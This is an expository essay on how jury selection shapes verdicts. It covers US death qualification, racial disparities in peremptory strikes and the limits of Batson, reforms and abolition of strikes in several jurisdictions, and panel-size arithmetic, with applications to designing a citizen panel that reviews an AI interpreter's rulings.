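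Higher courts rarely overturn a judge's decision to remove a candidate for cause, because much depends on the candidate's tone and manner, which a transcript does not record. Under *Witt*, the judge does not have to write down a reason, so an auditor may find only a few questions in the file, followed by an instruction to step down.

The law sets no limit on the number of removals for cause because a limit could force a court to seat people it had already found biased. Only the definition of bias restricts these removals, so whoever writes that definition can remove a large part of the pool.

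### Screening for views on the death penalty

In American death penalty trials, the same jury has traditionally decided both guilt and sentence. Before the trial, courts remove people who would refuse to impose a death sentence, a practice called death qualification. This also excludes those people from deciding guilt.

Illinois had a very broad rule for removing candidates when it tried William Witherspoon for murder in 1960. State law let the prosecution remove anyone with "conscientious scruples" against the death penalty. The judge said early on, "Let's get these conscientious objectors out of the way", and removed 47 candidates, nearly half the pool. Only five had said they would never vote for death. One woman had said only that she would not like to be responsible for deciding that somebody should die.

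In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence, but not the conviction, because opponents of the death penalty had been kept off the jury. Illinois law let the jury choose between prison and death, so an opponent of the death penalty could follow it as faithfully as a supporter. A jury without opponents could not represent a country where a 1966 poll found 42 percent in favor of the death penalty and 47 percent against. States could still remove people who made it "unmistakably clear" that they would always vote against death or could not judge guilt fairly.

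*Witt* relaxed this standard. A judge may now remove a candidate whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their work as a juror, and the proof no longer has to be unmistakable. The Court reasoned that many capital juries now answer specific questions set by statute, so jurors must be willing to answer truthfully even if their answers lead to a death sentence.

In *Witt*, a prosecutor asked a candidate named Colby whether her beliefs would "interfere" with her sitting as a juror, and she said she was afraid they would. The judge dismissed her without questioning her himself. An appeals court found "interfere" too vague, since a belief can interfere by making a task upsetting or by making it impossible. The Supreme Court trusted the judge's impression and noted that the defence had not objected.

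The Court also argued that some people cannot describe their own views clearly. Its example was a candidate in another case who kept saying that he did not know whether he could vote for a death sentence. The judge insisted on a yes or no, and the man eventually agreed that he would automatically vote against it. He was uncertain, but being pressed for a definite answer may have led him to give the one that disqualified him.

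### Whether the remaining jurors convict more often

*The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict* (Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth, 1984) tested whether the *Witherspoon* screen also affects verdicts on guilt. The researchers recruited 288 people and left out anyone who could not judge guilt fairly in a capital case. The participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour video of a simulated homicide trial, including the judge's instructions, and gave a first verdict. Most then deliberated for an hour in juries of twelve. Nine juries contained only people who would pass the screen, and ten included two to four people who would not.

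People who passed the screen were significantly more likely to vote guilty, both before and after deliberation. Members of the mixed juries generally remembered the evidence better and were more critical of the witnesses, even after the researchers allowed for their views on the death penalty. They were also less satisfied with their juries.

Earlier studies reviewed by Cowan and colleagues found differences in the same direction. Goldberg gave 16 short written cases to 200 college students in Georgia, and Jurow played recordings of two simulated murder trials to 211 employees of one company. The table shows how often each group voted to convict.

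| Study | Would pass the screen | Would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg (1970), written cases | 75% | 69% |
| Jurow (1971), first trial | 44.7% | 33.3% |
| Jurow (1971), second trial | 60% | 42.9% |

Goldberg used the older, broader question about scruples, and her result could be due to chance. Only about a tenth of Jurow's sample would have failed the screen, so a few different votes would change the percentages substantially.

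Hans Zeisel asked real jurors in Chicago and New York how they had voted on the first ballot in felony trials. He grouped 464 votes by how the whole jury had split, to roughly compare jurors who had heard equally strong evidence. In 10 of the 11 groups, jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often than jurors with them.

These studies do not show that opposing the death penalty makes people slower to convict, but a designer does not need to know whether it does, because the screen removes people along with all their other attitudes. Jurors who pass it are more likely to treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt and worry less about convicting the innocent, according to research Justice Thurgood Marshall cited in his dissent in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court case about the screen's effect on verdicts of guilt.

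Marshall estimated that the screen removes 11 to 17 percent or more of otherwise impartial candidates. If the share is 15 percent, the figures from Jurow's second trial imply that screening would raise the average first vote for conviction from about 57 to 60 percent. That change is small, but without screening, about 86 percent of randomly chosen juries of twelve would include at least one person whom the screen would remove (1 minus 0.85 to the twelfth power), and one person can prevent a conviction if the verdict must be unanimous.

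### Why the Court allowed the screen

An Arkansas judge removed eight candidates from the jury for Ardia McCree's trial because they could never vote for the death penalty. The jury convicted McCree of a murder committed during a 1978 robbery but chose life imprisonment, so he challenged only the guilty verdict. Two lower federal courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court did not.

The majority first criticised his evidence. Only six of his fifteen studies measured votes on guilt, and the Court had already found three of those inadequate in *Witherspoon*. The participants in the other three were not sworn jurors deciding a real case, and two of these studies involved no deliberation. The majority mainly objected that only Cowan and colleagues had separated out people who could not judge guilt fairly in a capital case, whom a state may remove anyway. In their study, such people made up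 about 37 percent of those who failed the screen.

That is a good reason to distrust the size of the earlier estimates. But Cowan and colleagues found a difference after leaving these people out, and Zeisel's jurors had decided real cases. Each study has flaws that another avoids, and their agreement makes it likely that the screen removes people who are less ready to convict. None of them shows how often the screen changes a jury's final verdict.

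The majority then assumed that screened juries convict somewhat more often, but upheld the screen anyway. It held that the fair cross-section requirement applies to jury pools, not seated juries. It also thought the requirement did not protect a group defined only by an attitude that prevents its members from doing a juror's job. Opponents of the death penalty could still serve in noncapital trials, and in capital ones if they were willing to set their views aside.

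McCree also argued that removing these people had slanted the jury. The majority replied that the same twelve jurors could have been seated by luck, and that nobody would then have called them partial. This is a weak argument because a biased selection process is still biased even if a fair one could have produced the same jury.

The majority argued more convincingly that judges could not be expected to balance every jury by party, age and occupation, but McCree was asking only that courts stop removing one group from the decision on guilt. A state could let that group help decide guilt and use a second jury for the sentence. The majority objected that witnesses would have to testify twice. It added that jurors with lingering doubts about guilt sometimes spare a defendant's life, and that he might lose this benefit with a new jury.

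The prosecution also controls when the screen applies. A prosecutor can obtain a screened jury by announcing that he will seek the death penalty, then drop the request after the conviction. McCree alleged that prosecutors often did this. The majority did not address the allegation because prosecutors had not done so in his case, and Marshall replied that no defendant could ever prove the prosecutor's motive with any certainty.

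### Whom the screen removes

Women, Black people and the poor are more likely to fail the screen for views on the death penalty, according to survey research cited by Cowan and colleagues. *Deference Spillover* (Yang, 2025) reports a study by Aliza Cover of eleven capital trials in Louisiana over five years, in which judges removed 22 percent of candidates for opposing the death penalty. In the seven trials with individual data on race, judges removed about a third of all Black candidates for this reason alone.

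As public support for a law falls, a test of willingness to apply it excludes more people even if its wording stays the same, and the panel may become steadily less representative of the community. In a more recent survey of 480 jurors, also reported by Yang, 32 percent said they would automatically refuse to consider a death sentence.

Racial differences in removals for cause go beyond views on the death penalty. Frampton, in *For Cause* (2020), found large racial disparities in nearly 400 trials in Louisiana and part of Mississippi. He argues that such removals have no effective standard and receive little serious review. Judges may have treated similar answers differently, which better supervision would address. They may also have applied one standard evenly to answers that Black candidates give more often, such as reporting a bad experience with the police. Addressing that would require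 changing what counts as bias.

Yang, who argues for stricter review, describes how federal courts came to defer even to mistaken removals. In a Kentucky case, a candidate said he could consider every penalty but was not absolutely certain about the death penalty. The judge misremembered this as a refusal and removed him, and the Supreme Court let the removal stand in *White v. Wheeler* (2015). Yang found no state prisoner who had since won a federal challenge to such a removal.

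California's highest court is stricter. If a judge removed someone based only on a written questionnaire, the court reads the answers afresh, since the judge had no impression of the person to rely on. It has overturned several death sentences after such reviews. In one case, the candidate had written that her religion gave her no right to decide whether a person should die, but also that she could set her feelings aside.

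### Security checks on British jurors

British prosecutors sometimes checked the backgrounds of potential jurors without questioning them. The practice became widely known in 1978 through the "ABC" trial, named after the defendants Crispin Aubrey, John Berry and Duncan Campbell. Aubrey and Campbell were journalists who had interviewed Berry, a former soldier, about his work in signals intelligence. Prosecutors charged all three under the Official Secrets Act.

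During the trial, the defence learned that the prosecution had vetted the jury pool. The judge stopped the trial after a television programme mentioned that the foreman was a former member of the SAS, an army special forces regiment, and a second jury heard the case. The Attorney General then published guidelines from 1975 that allowed checks in certain security and terrorism cases. Prosecutors could use the results to make a candidate stand by without giving a reason, which usually kept the candidate off the jury.

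One argument for such checks is that jurors in a secrets trial may hear sensitive evidence and pass it on. But the files can also record a person's political activities, and removing people for those would favour the government in trials where it has a strong interest in the result. A candidate who fails a secret check also has no chance to correct a mistake, whereas in open questioning both sides hear the answer and can dispute what it means.

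### Willingness to apply a text and agreement with a reading

Some screening is hard to avoid. Suppose a panel member announces that she will vote against any ruling based on a clause she considers unjust, whatever the clause means. She is no longer interpreting the text, and if the panel must be unanimous, she can block any such ruling by herself. She then has more influence than colleagues who have put their own preferences aside. A screen that removes only people like her does not penalise her opinion, since anyone who shares it may still serve if they are willing to follow the law.

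A requirement that candidates "follow the law" is clear only if somebody has already settled what the law requires. The judge does that in an ordinary trial, but a panel reviewing an AI interpreter would have to do it itself. Screening that treated the interpreter's past rulings as the law would remove the people most likely to overturn them.

Suppose a founding text requires a weekly day of rest, and the interpreter has ruled that answering work messages breaks the rule. A screener could ask, "Will you apply the rest-day rule even if you dislike the result?" Candidates can honestly say yes whether or not they agree with the ruling. But if the screener asks, "Could you penalise someone for answering messages on the rest day?", candidates who think the interpreter misread the text will say no and lose their places.

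A designer can therefore check each question against the readings that are seriously in dispute. A question tests agreement if a sincere supporter of one of those readings would have to fail it. The check depends on the quality of the list of readings, so someone other than the interpreter's operator should draw it up.

Small changes in a test's wording can change which candidates it removes. Texas once removed candidates who refused to swear that the possibility of a death sentence would not "affect" their deliberations. The US Supreme Court rejected this use of the oath in *Adams v. Texas* (1980), because some candidates who refused meant only that they would take the task more seriously.

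The federal trial of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers, produced a harder case. The judge removed a prospective juror, a former public defender, who could vote for death only in an "exceedingly rare case" and gave genocide as an example. The judge concluded that he had ruled out a death sentence for Tsarnaev before hearing the evidence, and an appeals court upheld the removal in 2024. But if the law lets jurors decide which murders deserve death, a juror who would reserve it for very few may still be applying the law. Asking whether he could consider death on the facts of this case would have tested his willingness more directly than asking for examples.

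A screen should also apply equally to bias in either direction. *Witherspoon* cites a North Carolina trial in which the court let a man serve who thought it his duty to sentence every convicted murderer to death, but dismissed people with scruples about the death penalty without further questions. On a review panel, a candidate who would uphold every ruling is as unfit as one who would overturn every ruling, but a loyalty test would exclude only the candidate who would overturn them.

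A few candidates in any pool will refuse to apply a text whatever it says. But when a screener removes nearly half the pool on one ground, as the judge did at Witherspoon's trial, the screener is more likely to be removing people for a common opinion than for an inability to serve.

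## Peremptory challenges and the attempts to police them

A lawyer who cannot persuade a judge that a candidate is biased may still remove that candidate with a peremptory challenge, or strike. The law limits the number of strikes, but a few are enough to remove every member of a small minority. Suppose 20 candidates are left, 4 of them from a minority, and 12 will serve. A random draw would produce a jury with no minority members about 1.4 percent of the time. If each side has 4 strikes, either side can guarantee that result by striking all 4 minority candidates.

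### What a few strikes can do

There are 125,970 ways to choose 12 people from 20, and 1,820 of them include only majority candidates, which gives the 1.4 percent. The table shows how that figure changes if one side uses all its strikes on minority candidates, the other side strikes only majority candidates, and the court fills the jury at random from those who remain.

| Strikes per side | Minority candidates left | Chance of a jury with no minority member |
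|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 20 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3 of 18 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2 of 16 | 5% |
| 3 | 1 of 14 | 14% |
| 4 | 0 of 12 | 100% |

The other side cannot stop this, because a strike can remove a candidate but not protect one. It also cannot remove the whole majority in return, because using all 4 of its strikes on them would leave 12 of the 16, enough to fill the jury. Giving both sides the same number of strikes therefore favours the side that wants to remove the smaller group.

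Real limits on peremptory strikes can be high enough for one side to remove every member of a minority. In a Missouri death penalty trial, each side has nine strikes, so the lawyers need about 30 candidates to end up with 12 jurors. If a fifth of those candidates belonged to a minority, one side could remove all six and have three strikes left.

### All at once or one at a time

In 1978, Steven Brams and Morton Davis modelled striking as a game. Each candidate has some probability of voting to convict, and both sides learn it during questioning. A conviction needs every juror's vote, so the model multiplies the jurors' probabilities. If each of the twelve jurors has a 95 percent probability of voting to convict, the jury convicts 54 percent of the time. If one juror's probability is 50 percent, the figure drops to 28 percent. This is why a prosecutor tries to identify the one or two people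 least ready to convict.

Moro and Van der Linden (2024), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, use an extended version of this model to compare two common procedures. In the struck procedure, lawyers question everyone who could serve before they strike anyone, and each side then strikes people from the end of the ranking least favourable to it. In strike and replace, lawyers see one candidate or a small group at a time and must decide whether to strike without knowing who comes next. Each side's best strategy is then to set a threshold. The defence strikes anyone above one value, the prosecution strikes anyone below a lower value, and people in between serve. Both thresholds move as the seats fill and the strikes run out.

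Suppose a court needs just one juror, each side has one strike, and the candidates' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only the defence still has its strike, it will remove anyone above 0.5, the average for the next candidate, and the juror's probability will average 0.375. If only the prosecution still has its strike, the average is 0.625. The prosecution will therefore strike the first candidate if their probability is below 0.375, and the defence will do so if it is above 0.625.

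The table gives the chance that the juror comes from the people least ready to convict.

| Method | From the lowest tenth | From the lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no strikes | 10% | 20% |
| One at a time | 7.5% | 15% |
| All at once | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of the population and its members are less ready to convict than anyone else. The last column is then the minority's chance of filling any given seat. Showing all the candidates at once is the best of the three methods at removing extreme jurors, so it also removes the most minority jurors. If the minority's views were spread like everyone else's, its chance would be 20 percent under all three methods.

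Moro and Van der Linden prove that the struck procedure is always better at excluding sufficiently extreme jurors. The strike-and-replace procedure seats more minority jurors when the minority is small and the two groups' views barely overlap. Simulations suggest that this also holds for larger minorities and some overlap. Under either procedure, allowing more strikes reduces the number of both extreme jurors and minority jurors.

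The number of strikes may matter more than the order in which lawyers see prospective jurors. In one set of simulations, each side had between 2 and 18 strikes under strike and replace. For every number, a struck procedure with fewer strikes produced fewer juries with an extreme member and seated more minority jurors. This result will not hold for every population, but a designer worried about both extreme jurors and minority representation could start by cutting the number of strikes.

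Moro and Van der Linden (2021) applied the model to 99 trials of Black defendants in one Mississippi court district, but left these results out of a later draft. Most of the trials used a struck procedure with six strikes a side. They estimated that a switch to strike and replace would raise the Black share of jurors only from about 25 to 26 percent but lower the conviction rate by 8 points, to 75 percent. The share of juries with at least one member from the tenth of candidates least ready to convict would rise from under 1 percent to almost 7 percent, and this increase probably accounts for most of the drop in convictions.

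These estimates are rough, and the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. In the model, 25 percent of jurors under the existing procedure are Black, compared with about 30 percent in the actual trials. The model also implies that the average white candidate had a 99 percent chance of voting to convict.

### Whom lawyers strike

David Baldus and colleagues (2001) studied 317 death penalty trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997. Prosecutors struck 51 percent of the Black candidates they could have struck and 26 percent of the others. Defence lawyers struck 26 percent of Black candidates and 54 percent of the others. Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien (2012) found that prosecutors in 173 death penalty proceedings in North Carolina struck about 53 percent of Black candidates and 26 percent of everyone else.

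A gap like this does not prove that race was the reason. Black candidates are more likely to have doubts about the death penalty, for instance, and a prosecutor may lawfully strike people for that. Grosso and O'Brien allowed for such differences and the gap remained. The American Statistical Association's *Batson's Blind Spot* describes a study of 2,282 candidates in Mississippi that adjusted for 120 factors, including the candidates' answers in voir dire, the judge, the prosecutor and the type of crime. The strike rate was still 37 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for comparable white candidates, with a margin of error from 31 to 42. Such a study cannot adjust for a candidate's tone of voice, but tone would have to differ enormously by race to explain a gap of that size.

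The two sides' strikes partly cancel out. In the 99 Mississippi trials, white people made up 93 percent of the people struck by the defence but only 22 percent of those struck by the prosecution. As a result, the white share rose only from 66 percent of the pool to 70 percent of the jurors. Strikes do most of their damage in trials where the minority is small enough for one side to remove nearly all of it, so an auditor who looked only at the average could miss the harm.

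The best-known example comes from the same district. Curtis Flowers, a Black man, stood trial six times for the same 1996 murders in Winona, Mississippi. District attorney Doug Evans prosecuted him each time and struck 41 of the 42 Black candidates he could have struck, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row in Racial Bias* (2026). The four juries with at most one Black member all convicted him. The other two, with five and three Black members, could not agree on a verdict.

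Six trials are too few to establish a cause, and the evidence was not identical each time. Still, it is rare for several juries to hear largely the same case. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the US Supreme Court overturned the last conviction by seven votes to two, citing the record of strikes over all six trials. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

### Batson's three steps

Before 1986, a defendant who objected to racial strikes had to show that the prosecutor had removed Black people in case after case. Few could, because courts seldom kept the records. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had struck all four Black candidates at a Black man's burglary trial. The US Supreme Court ruled that a defendant could prove discrimination from the strikes in his own trial. The procedure it set out has three steps:

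1. The defendant points to facts suggesting that a strike was based on race, such as the share of Black candidates struck.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason that does not mention race.
3. The defence may argue that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one, and the judge decides whether the strike was deliberately discriminatory.

Later rulings applied the same procedure to defence lawyers and to civil trials. *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended it to strikes based on sex. The state had sued a man to prove that he was a child's father, and used nine of its ten strikes on men. He used nearly all of his on women, and an all-female jury found against him. The Supreme Court held that neither side may strike people because of their sex. Lawyers may still strike people because of their age, job or politics.

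Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result in *Batson* but predicted that it would not end racial strikes, and that only abolishing peremptory challenges could. Justice Stephen Breyer argued along similar lines in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), describing the weaknesses of each step of the *Batson* test. Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, quote both opinions.

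At the first step, a lawyer who strikes only some of the minority candidates may never have to explain why. In the pool of 20, four random strikes would remove at least two of the four minority candidates about 16 percent of the time. Striking two of them therefore looks like chance, though it more than triples the risk of a jury with no minority member.

At the second step, almost any reason is enough, since it need not be persuasive or even plausible. Lawyers can find one for practically any candidate in the person's hair, job or manner of speaking. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022) cites a prosecutor who disapproved of a candidate's shoes, and strikes against one person for being too quiet and another for being too loud. Longreads quotes an investigation by the reporter Hannah McAlilly into Mississippi trials, in which prosecutors struck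 a Black woman for "red dyed hair" and a Black man for his ponytail.

Some reasons given for strikes do not mention race but are closely correlated with it. At Willie Manning's death penalty trial in Mississippi in 1994, prosecutors struck six of nine Black prospective jurors. According to the ACLU of Mississippi, a civil liberties group, the prosecutors' reasons included that someone read *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines with mainly Black readers, or lived in an "extremely bad neighborhood".

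At the third step, a judge must decide why a lawyer struck a candidate, and the lawyer may not know. In a 2007 experiment, Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor and strike one of two candidates, and varied which of the two was Black. Participants struck the same candidate more often when that candidate was Black, but they seldom mentioned race when explaining their choice and instead cited something in the candidate's profile. A judge would have had little reason to doubt these explanations.

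The most useful evidence at this stage is a side-by-side comparison. If a prosecutor strikes a Black candidate for having a brother in prison but keeps a white candidate who also has one, the brother was probably not the reason. *It's Still About Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020) describes how such comparisons decided *Miller-El*, where prosecutors had removed ten of eleven Black candidates, and later helped Flowers.

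This comparison fails if no white candidate gave a similar answer, and a prosecutor can make that more likely by asking white candidates fewer questions. At Flowers's sixth trial, the prosecution put 145 questions to the five Black candidates it struck and 12 to the eleven white jurors. Someone who answers 29 questions is much more likely to say something objectionable than someone who answers one, so an auditor should count questions as well as strikes.

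A claim backed by strong evidence may still take many years to succeed. By Justice Breyer's count, 23 judges considered Thomas Miller-El's claim over 17 years, and 16 of them saw no violation.

### A missing third step

In 2006, a Mississippi jury of eleven white people and one Black person convicted Terry Pitchford, who is Black, of murder during a robbery and sentenced him to death. The county was about 40 percent Black. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, 40 Black residents reported for jury service. The judge excused five on statutory grounds and removed 30 for cause, mostly because of their views on the death penalty. Evans, again the prosecutor, then struck four of the remaining five.

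Pitchford's lawyers objected, and the judge asked for reasons. Evans said that one candidate had come back to court 15 minutes late, that two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and that the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The judge called each reason race-neutral and went straight on to the defence's strikes. When the lawyers raised the matter again after jury selection, he told them their objections were already "clear in the record" and found no violation.

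Mississippi's highest court upheld the conviction, holding that Pitchford had lost the right to dispute the prosecutor's reasons because his lawyers had not done so at the trial. On 28 May 2026, in *Pitchford v. Cain*, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices called that conclusion unreasonable. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the trial judge had never carried out the third step, because the judge had neither let the defence answer the prosecutor's reasons nor decided whether they were the real ones.

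Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the four dissenters, read the transcript differently. He noted that Pitchford's lawyers had only repeated their point about the number of Black people on the jury, and had not compared any struck candidate with a white one. One of the lawyers later stated that she had failed to challenge the reasons for the strikes at trial. Federal courts may overturn a state court's reading of the facts only if it is unreasonable. The dissent is right that nobody can know what the lawyers would have argued, but it seems harsh to penalise their client because they did not press an objection that the judge had just assured them was safe.

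The ruling did not settle the main question, whether Evans struck the four candidates because they were Black. The Equal Justice Initiative reports that the Court sent the case back for a new trial, but the opinion orders only "further proceedings", and Gorsuch stressed that it does not dictate their form. A hearing on Evans's motives would have to rely on an old transcript and on memories from 2006.

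*Supreme Court misses chance to fix jury discrimination in Pitchford case*, a law professor's article in Our Tupelo, criticizes both opinions for treating *Batson* as a working safeguard and disagreeing only about whether Mississippi had followed it. The numbers support this criticism, since even a perfect application of *Batson*'s third step could have saved at most four Black candidates, and 35 were already gone.

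Stricter rulings also depend on lower courts to apply them. In *Clark v. Mississippi*, Sotomayor (2023) dissented when the Supreme Court declined to review another Mississippi death sentence, and warned that *Flowers* would be "toothless" in the state that most needed it. The defendant, Tony Terrell Clark, lost again in Mississippi's highest court. *Justice Sonia Sotomayor blasts Mississippi's Supreme Court over racial bias* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that she criticised that court's standard a second time in June 2026.

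### Judging strikes by how they look

Washington State kept strikes but changed the test in 2018. Under its General Rule 37, a judge must refuse a strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, whether or not the lawyer meant to discriminate. The rule's objective observer knows that unconscious bias has kept people off juries. Judges therefore no longer need to call a lawyer a liar to refuse a strike, which many are reluctant to do.

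The rule also lists reasons that it presumes invalid, including distrust of the police, a close relationship with someone who has a conviction, having a child outside marriage, living in a high-crime neighbourhood and receiving state benefits. Three of Evans's four strikes in Pitchford's case involved reasons on this list, two for having brothers with convictions and one for being an unmarried father. So did the strike in Manning's case for living in an "extremely bad neighborhood". The rule also requires a lawyer who wants to strike someone for being inattentive or hostile to give notice, so that the judge or the other side can confirm the behaviour.

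California adopted a similar law, which took effect for criminal trials in 2022. Judges must disallow a challenge if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would see a protected trait as a factor in it. The law covers sex, sexual orientation and religion as well as race. A lawyer can rely on a reason that the law presumes invalid only with clear and convincing evidence that it is unrelated to prejudice and bears on the candidate's ability to be fair.

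These rules limit the neutral reasons that lawyers can give for a strike, but their lists of barred reasons need updating, because lawyers who cannot mention a bad neighbourhood will look for a reason that is not listed. Whoever can amend the list also controls which strikes are easy to defend. The rules can also hurt defendants, because they apply to both sides. A defence lawyer may lose a strike against a hostile juror if the judge thinks it looks based on race.

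North Carolina tried a different approach in 2009 with its Racial Justice Act, which let prisoners on death row use statistics from many trials to challenge their sentences. The legislature repealed it four years later, but earlier claims survived. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know* describes a ruling in favor of one of these prisoners, Hasson Bacote. The governor had already commuted his sentence, but the court ruled anyway because the decision was important for more than 100 pending claims. The state has appealed. Statistics from many trials can reveal a pattern that no single jury would show, but in this case they did so years after the trials had ended.

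### Abolishing strikes

Other places have removed strikes altogether, though not always from both sides.

| Place | Change | Who can still set a candidate aside without proving bias |
|---|---|---|
| Washington (2018) | Judge asks how a strike looks | Both sides, within the rule |
| California (2022) | Similar test, more protected traits | Both sides, within the law |
| Arizona (2022) | No strikes | Neither side |
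| England (1988) | No defence strikes | The Crown, by "stand by" |
| Canada (2019) | No strikes | The judge, to protect public confidence |

**England** cut the defence's strikes from seven to three in 1977 and abolished them in the Criminal Justice Act 1988. One complaint was that several defendants on trial together could pool their strikes and reshape the jury. The Crown kept its power to make a candidate "stand by", which sends that person to the back of the line, and has to give a reason only if the court runs out of other candidates. The limit on this power therefore depends on the size of the pool. With a pool of 40 and a jury of 12, the Crown could pass over 28 people without giving a reason.

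Guidelines from the Attorney General restrict the power to two situations. The first is a security or terrorism case in which an authorised check has raised a concern. The second is when the defence agrees that a candidate is plainly unsuitable, such as someone who cannot read in a trial full of documents. A later Attorney General could rewrite these guidelines without legislation, so English defendants depend on the prosecution's restraint.

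**Canada** abolished peremptory challenges in 2019, a year after a jury acquitted Gerald Stanley, a white farmer, of killing Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. Stanley's lawyers had struck every candidate who appeared to be Indigenous. Judges may now make candidates stand by to maintain public confidence in the justice system. This moves discretion from the parties to a neutral official, but public confidence is a vague standard, and an auditor would want a record of each use.

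**Arizona**'s highest court changed its rules in August 2021 to end peremptory strikes in trials from 1 January 2022. Two appeal judges had petitioned for the change, citing racial disparities in strikes and the time spent in court arguing about them. The Pima County Attorney's Office was the only prosecutor's office in the state to urge the court to make the change.

Halper and Kashner used Arizona's 2022 abolition of strikes to measure their effect on verdicts in Maricopa County, which has more than 60 percent of the state's population. Before 2022, juries were about 8 percentage points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than others facing the same charges. Afterwards they were about 6 points less likely. In neighbouring New Mexico, which kept strikes, the gap stayed flat. The comparison between the states suggests that abolition shifted the gap by about 13 points, with an uncertainty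 range of roughly 4 to 23. The shift was largest among judges whose trials had previously shown the widest gaps.

The result is encouraging but less solid than those from studies that rely on randomly drawn pools. Halper and Kashner guessed ethnicity from surnames and had no data on the jurors, so they could not check whether juries had changed. Some other change in Arizona around 2022 might have affected Hispanic defendants. Trials decided by a judge alone could help test for this, because abolition should not affect them. But there were so few that the estimate could have missed a change of 40 points. Halper and Kashner also found no sign that different kinds of defendants had started going to trial, though they could not see how strong the evidence was in each case.

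The make-up of juries seems to have moved in the same direction. Researchers cited in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries* found 6 percent more people of colour on criminal juries, and 15 percent more people who identified as Hispanic. They found no rise in hung juries or mistrials, which critics of abolition had feared. The conviction rate fell between 2019 and 2022, but the pandemic disrupted the courts in those years, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that abolition caused the drop.

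### The case for keeping strikes

Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors’ perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 judges, lawyers and other court workers. Judges supported eliminating peremptory challenges largely because it saved time. Many trial lawyers objected to losing control over jury selection and thought that trials had become less fair.

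Defence lawyers have good reasons for this view. A candidate who dislikes the defendant may not admit it, or may promise to be fair in a way that satisfies the judge. If the judge then refuses to remove the candidate for cause, an appeal is unlikely to help. Strikes also make it safer to ask hard questions. A lawyer who presses a candidate about racial prejudice may offend her, and without a strike may have to argue the case in front of her. Kostyshak and Sukhatme found that defendants did worse when their lawyers ran out of strikes, which suggests that lawyers can spot hostile jurors whom a judge would let through.

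Some members of minorities want strikes for another reason. Pardeep Singh Chouhan, who faced a murder charge in Ontario when Canada abolished them, argued that strikes gave a defendant from a minority some say in the makeup of a jury that might otherwise include nobody like him. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld abolition in *R v Chouhan* (2021), reasoning that random selection, removals for cause and the judge's instructions protected him well enough.

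The findings from Florida and Arizona are compatible because they concern different questions. A strike helps the side that uses it, so a defence lawyer facing a prosecutor with six strikes is right to want six as well, but a rule giving six to each side doesn't necessarily help defendants. In Moro and Van der Linden's Mississippi model, the conviction rate rose as both sides received more strikes, because Black candidates were the smaller group and the prosecution could remove a larger share of them. Where the people most sympathetic to a defendant are the majority, extra strikes on both sides would tend to help him.

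One way to meet the defence lawyers' concern is to take strikes away from the prosecution alone. *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives* (2025), a law review article, considers this option as "asymmetric elimination". It reverses the English arrangement and has some logic in criminal trials, where the state already has more power than the defendant. But it would still have let Stanley's lawyers remove Indigenous candidates. It would also leave victims with a jury that only the accused had been able to shape.

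The trial lawyers' complaint is strongest where judges are reluctant to remove people for cause. In an Arizona appeal court opinion, Judge Jacobs notes that parties must now rely on such removals alone. A jurisdiction that abolishes strikes should therefore expect more arguments over what counts as bias, and give lawyers enough time to find it through questioning. If judges respond by removing people more freely, they may exclude for cause the same kinds of people that strikes used to exclude.

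### How many strikes a review panel would need

Strikes presuppose two opposing sides. If a review panel heard challenges to an AI interpreter's rulings, the interpreter's operator might appear in every case, while the citizen on the other side might appear only once. The operator could learn from each case which answers from prospective panelists predict a vote to overturn, so it would have an advantage even if both sides had the same number of strikes.

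Suppose a fifth of the public reads a disputed clause differently from the interpreter. A pool of 20 would include about four such people, and an operator who could identify them could remove them all with about four strikes. A rule like *Batson* would not prevent this, because it bars strikes based on race or sex but not strikes based on how a person reads a text. If the rule were extended to cover readings, the judge would have to ask whether the operator struck someone for the opinion that the panel exists to consider, and the operator could easily give another reason.

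The simplest design has no strikes and leaves removals to an independent judge who must give reasons. Allowing each side one strike would give some protection against bias that a candidate conceals. In the pool of 20, it would raise the chance of a panel with no member of the minority only from 1.4 to 2.5 percent.

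## Panel size, voting rule and length of service

Rules on the number of seats, the number of votes needed for a decision, and the time each member serves also determine how much the make-up of a panel matters. Each rule can determine whether a minority on the panel has any influence, even if it doesn't mention a group.

### Seats and chance

If officials draw n members at random from a large pool, and a share p of the pool belongs to some group, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k members belong to it:

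[n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. When k is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one member is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A group that makes up 20 percent of the pool will have at least one member on 93 percent of 12-seat panels but only 74 percent of 6-seat panels.

Extra seats therefore help a small group get onto the panel, but they have a different effect when two large groups compete for a majority. If each side holds half the pool and everyone votes with their own side, each has a 50 percent chance of winning on a panel of any odd size. The table shows one side's chance after a new selection rule cuts its share of the pool to 45 percent.

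| Seats | Chance of a majority with 45% of the pool |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 401 | 2% |

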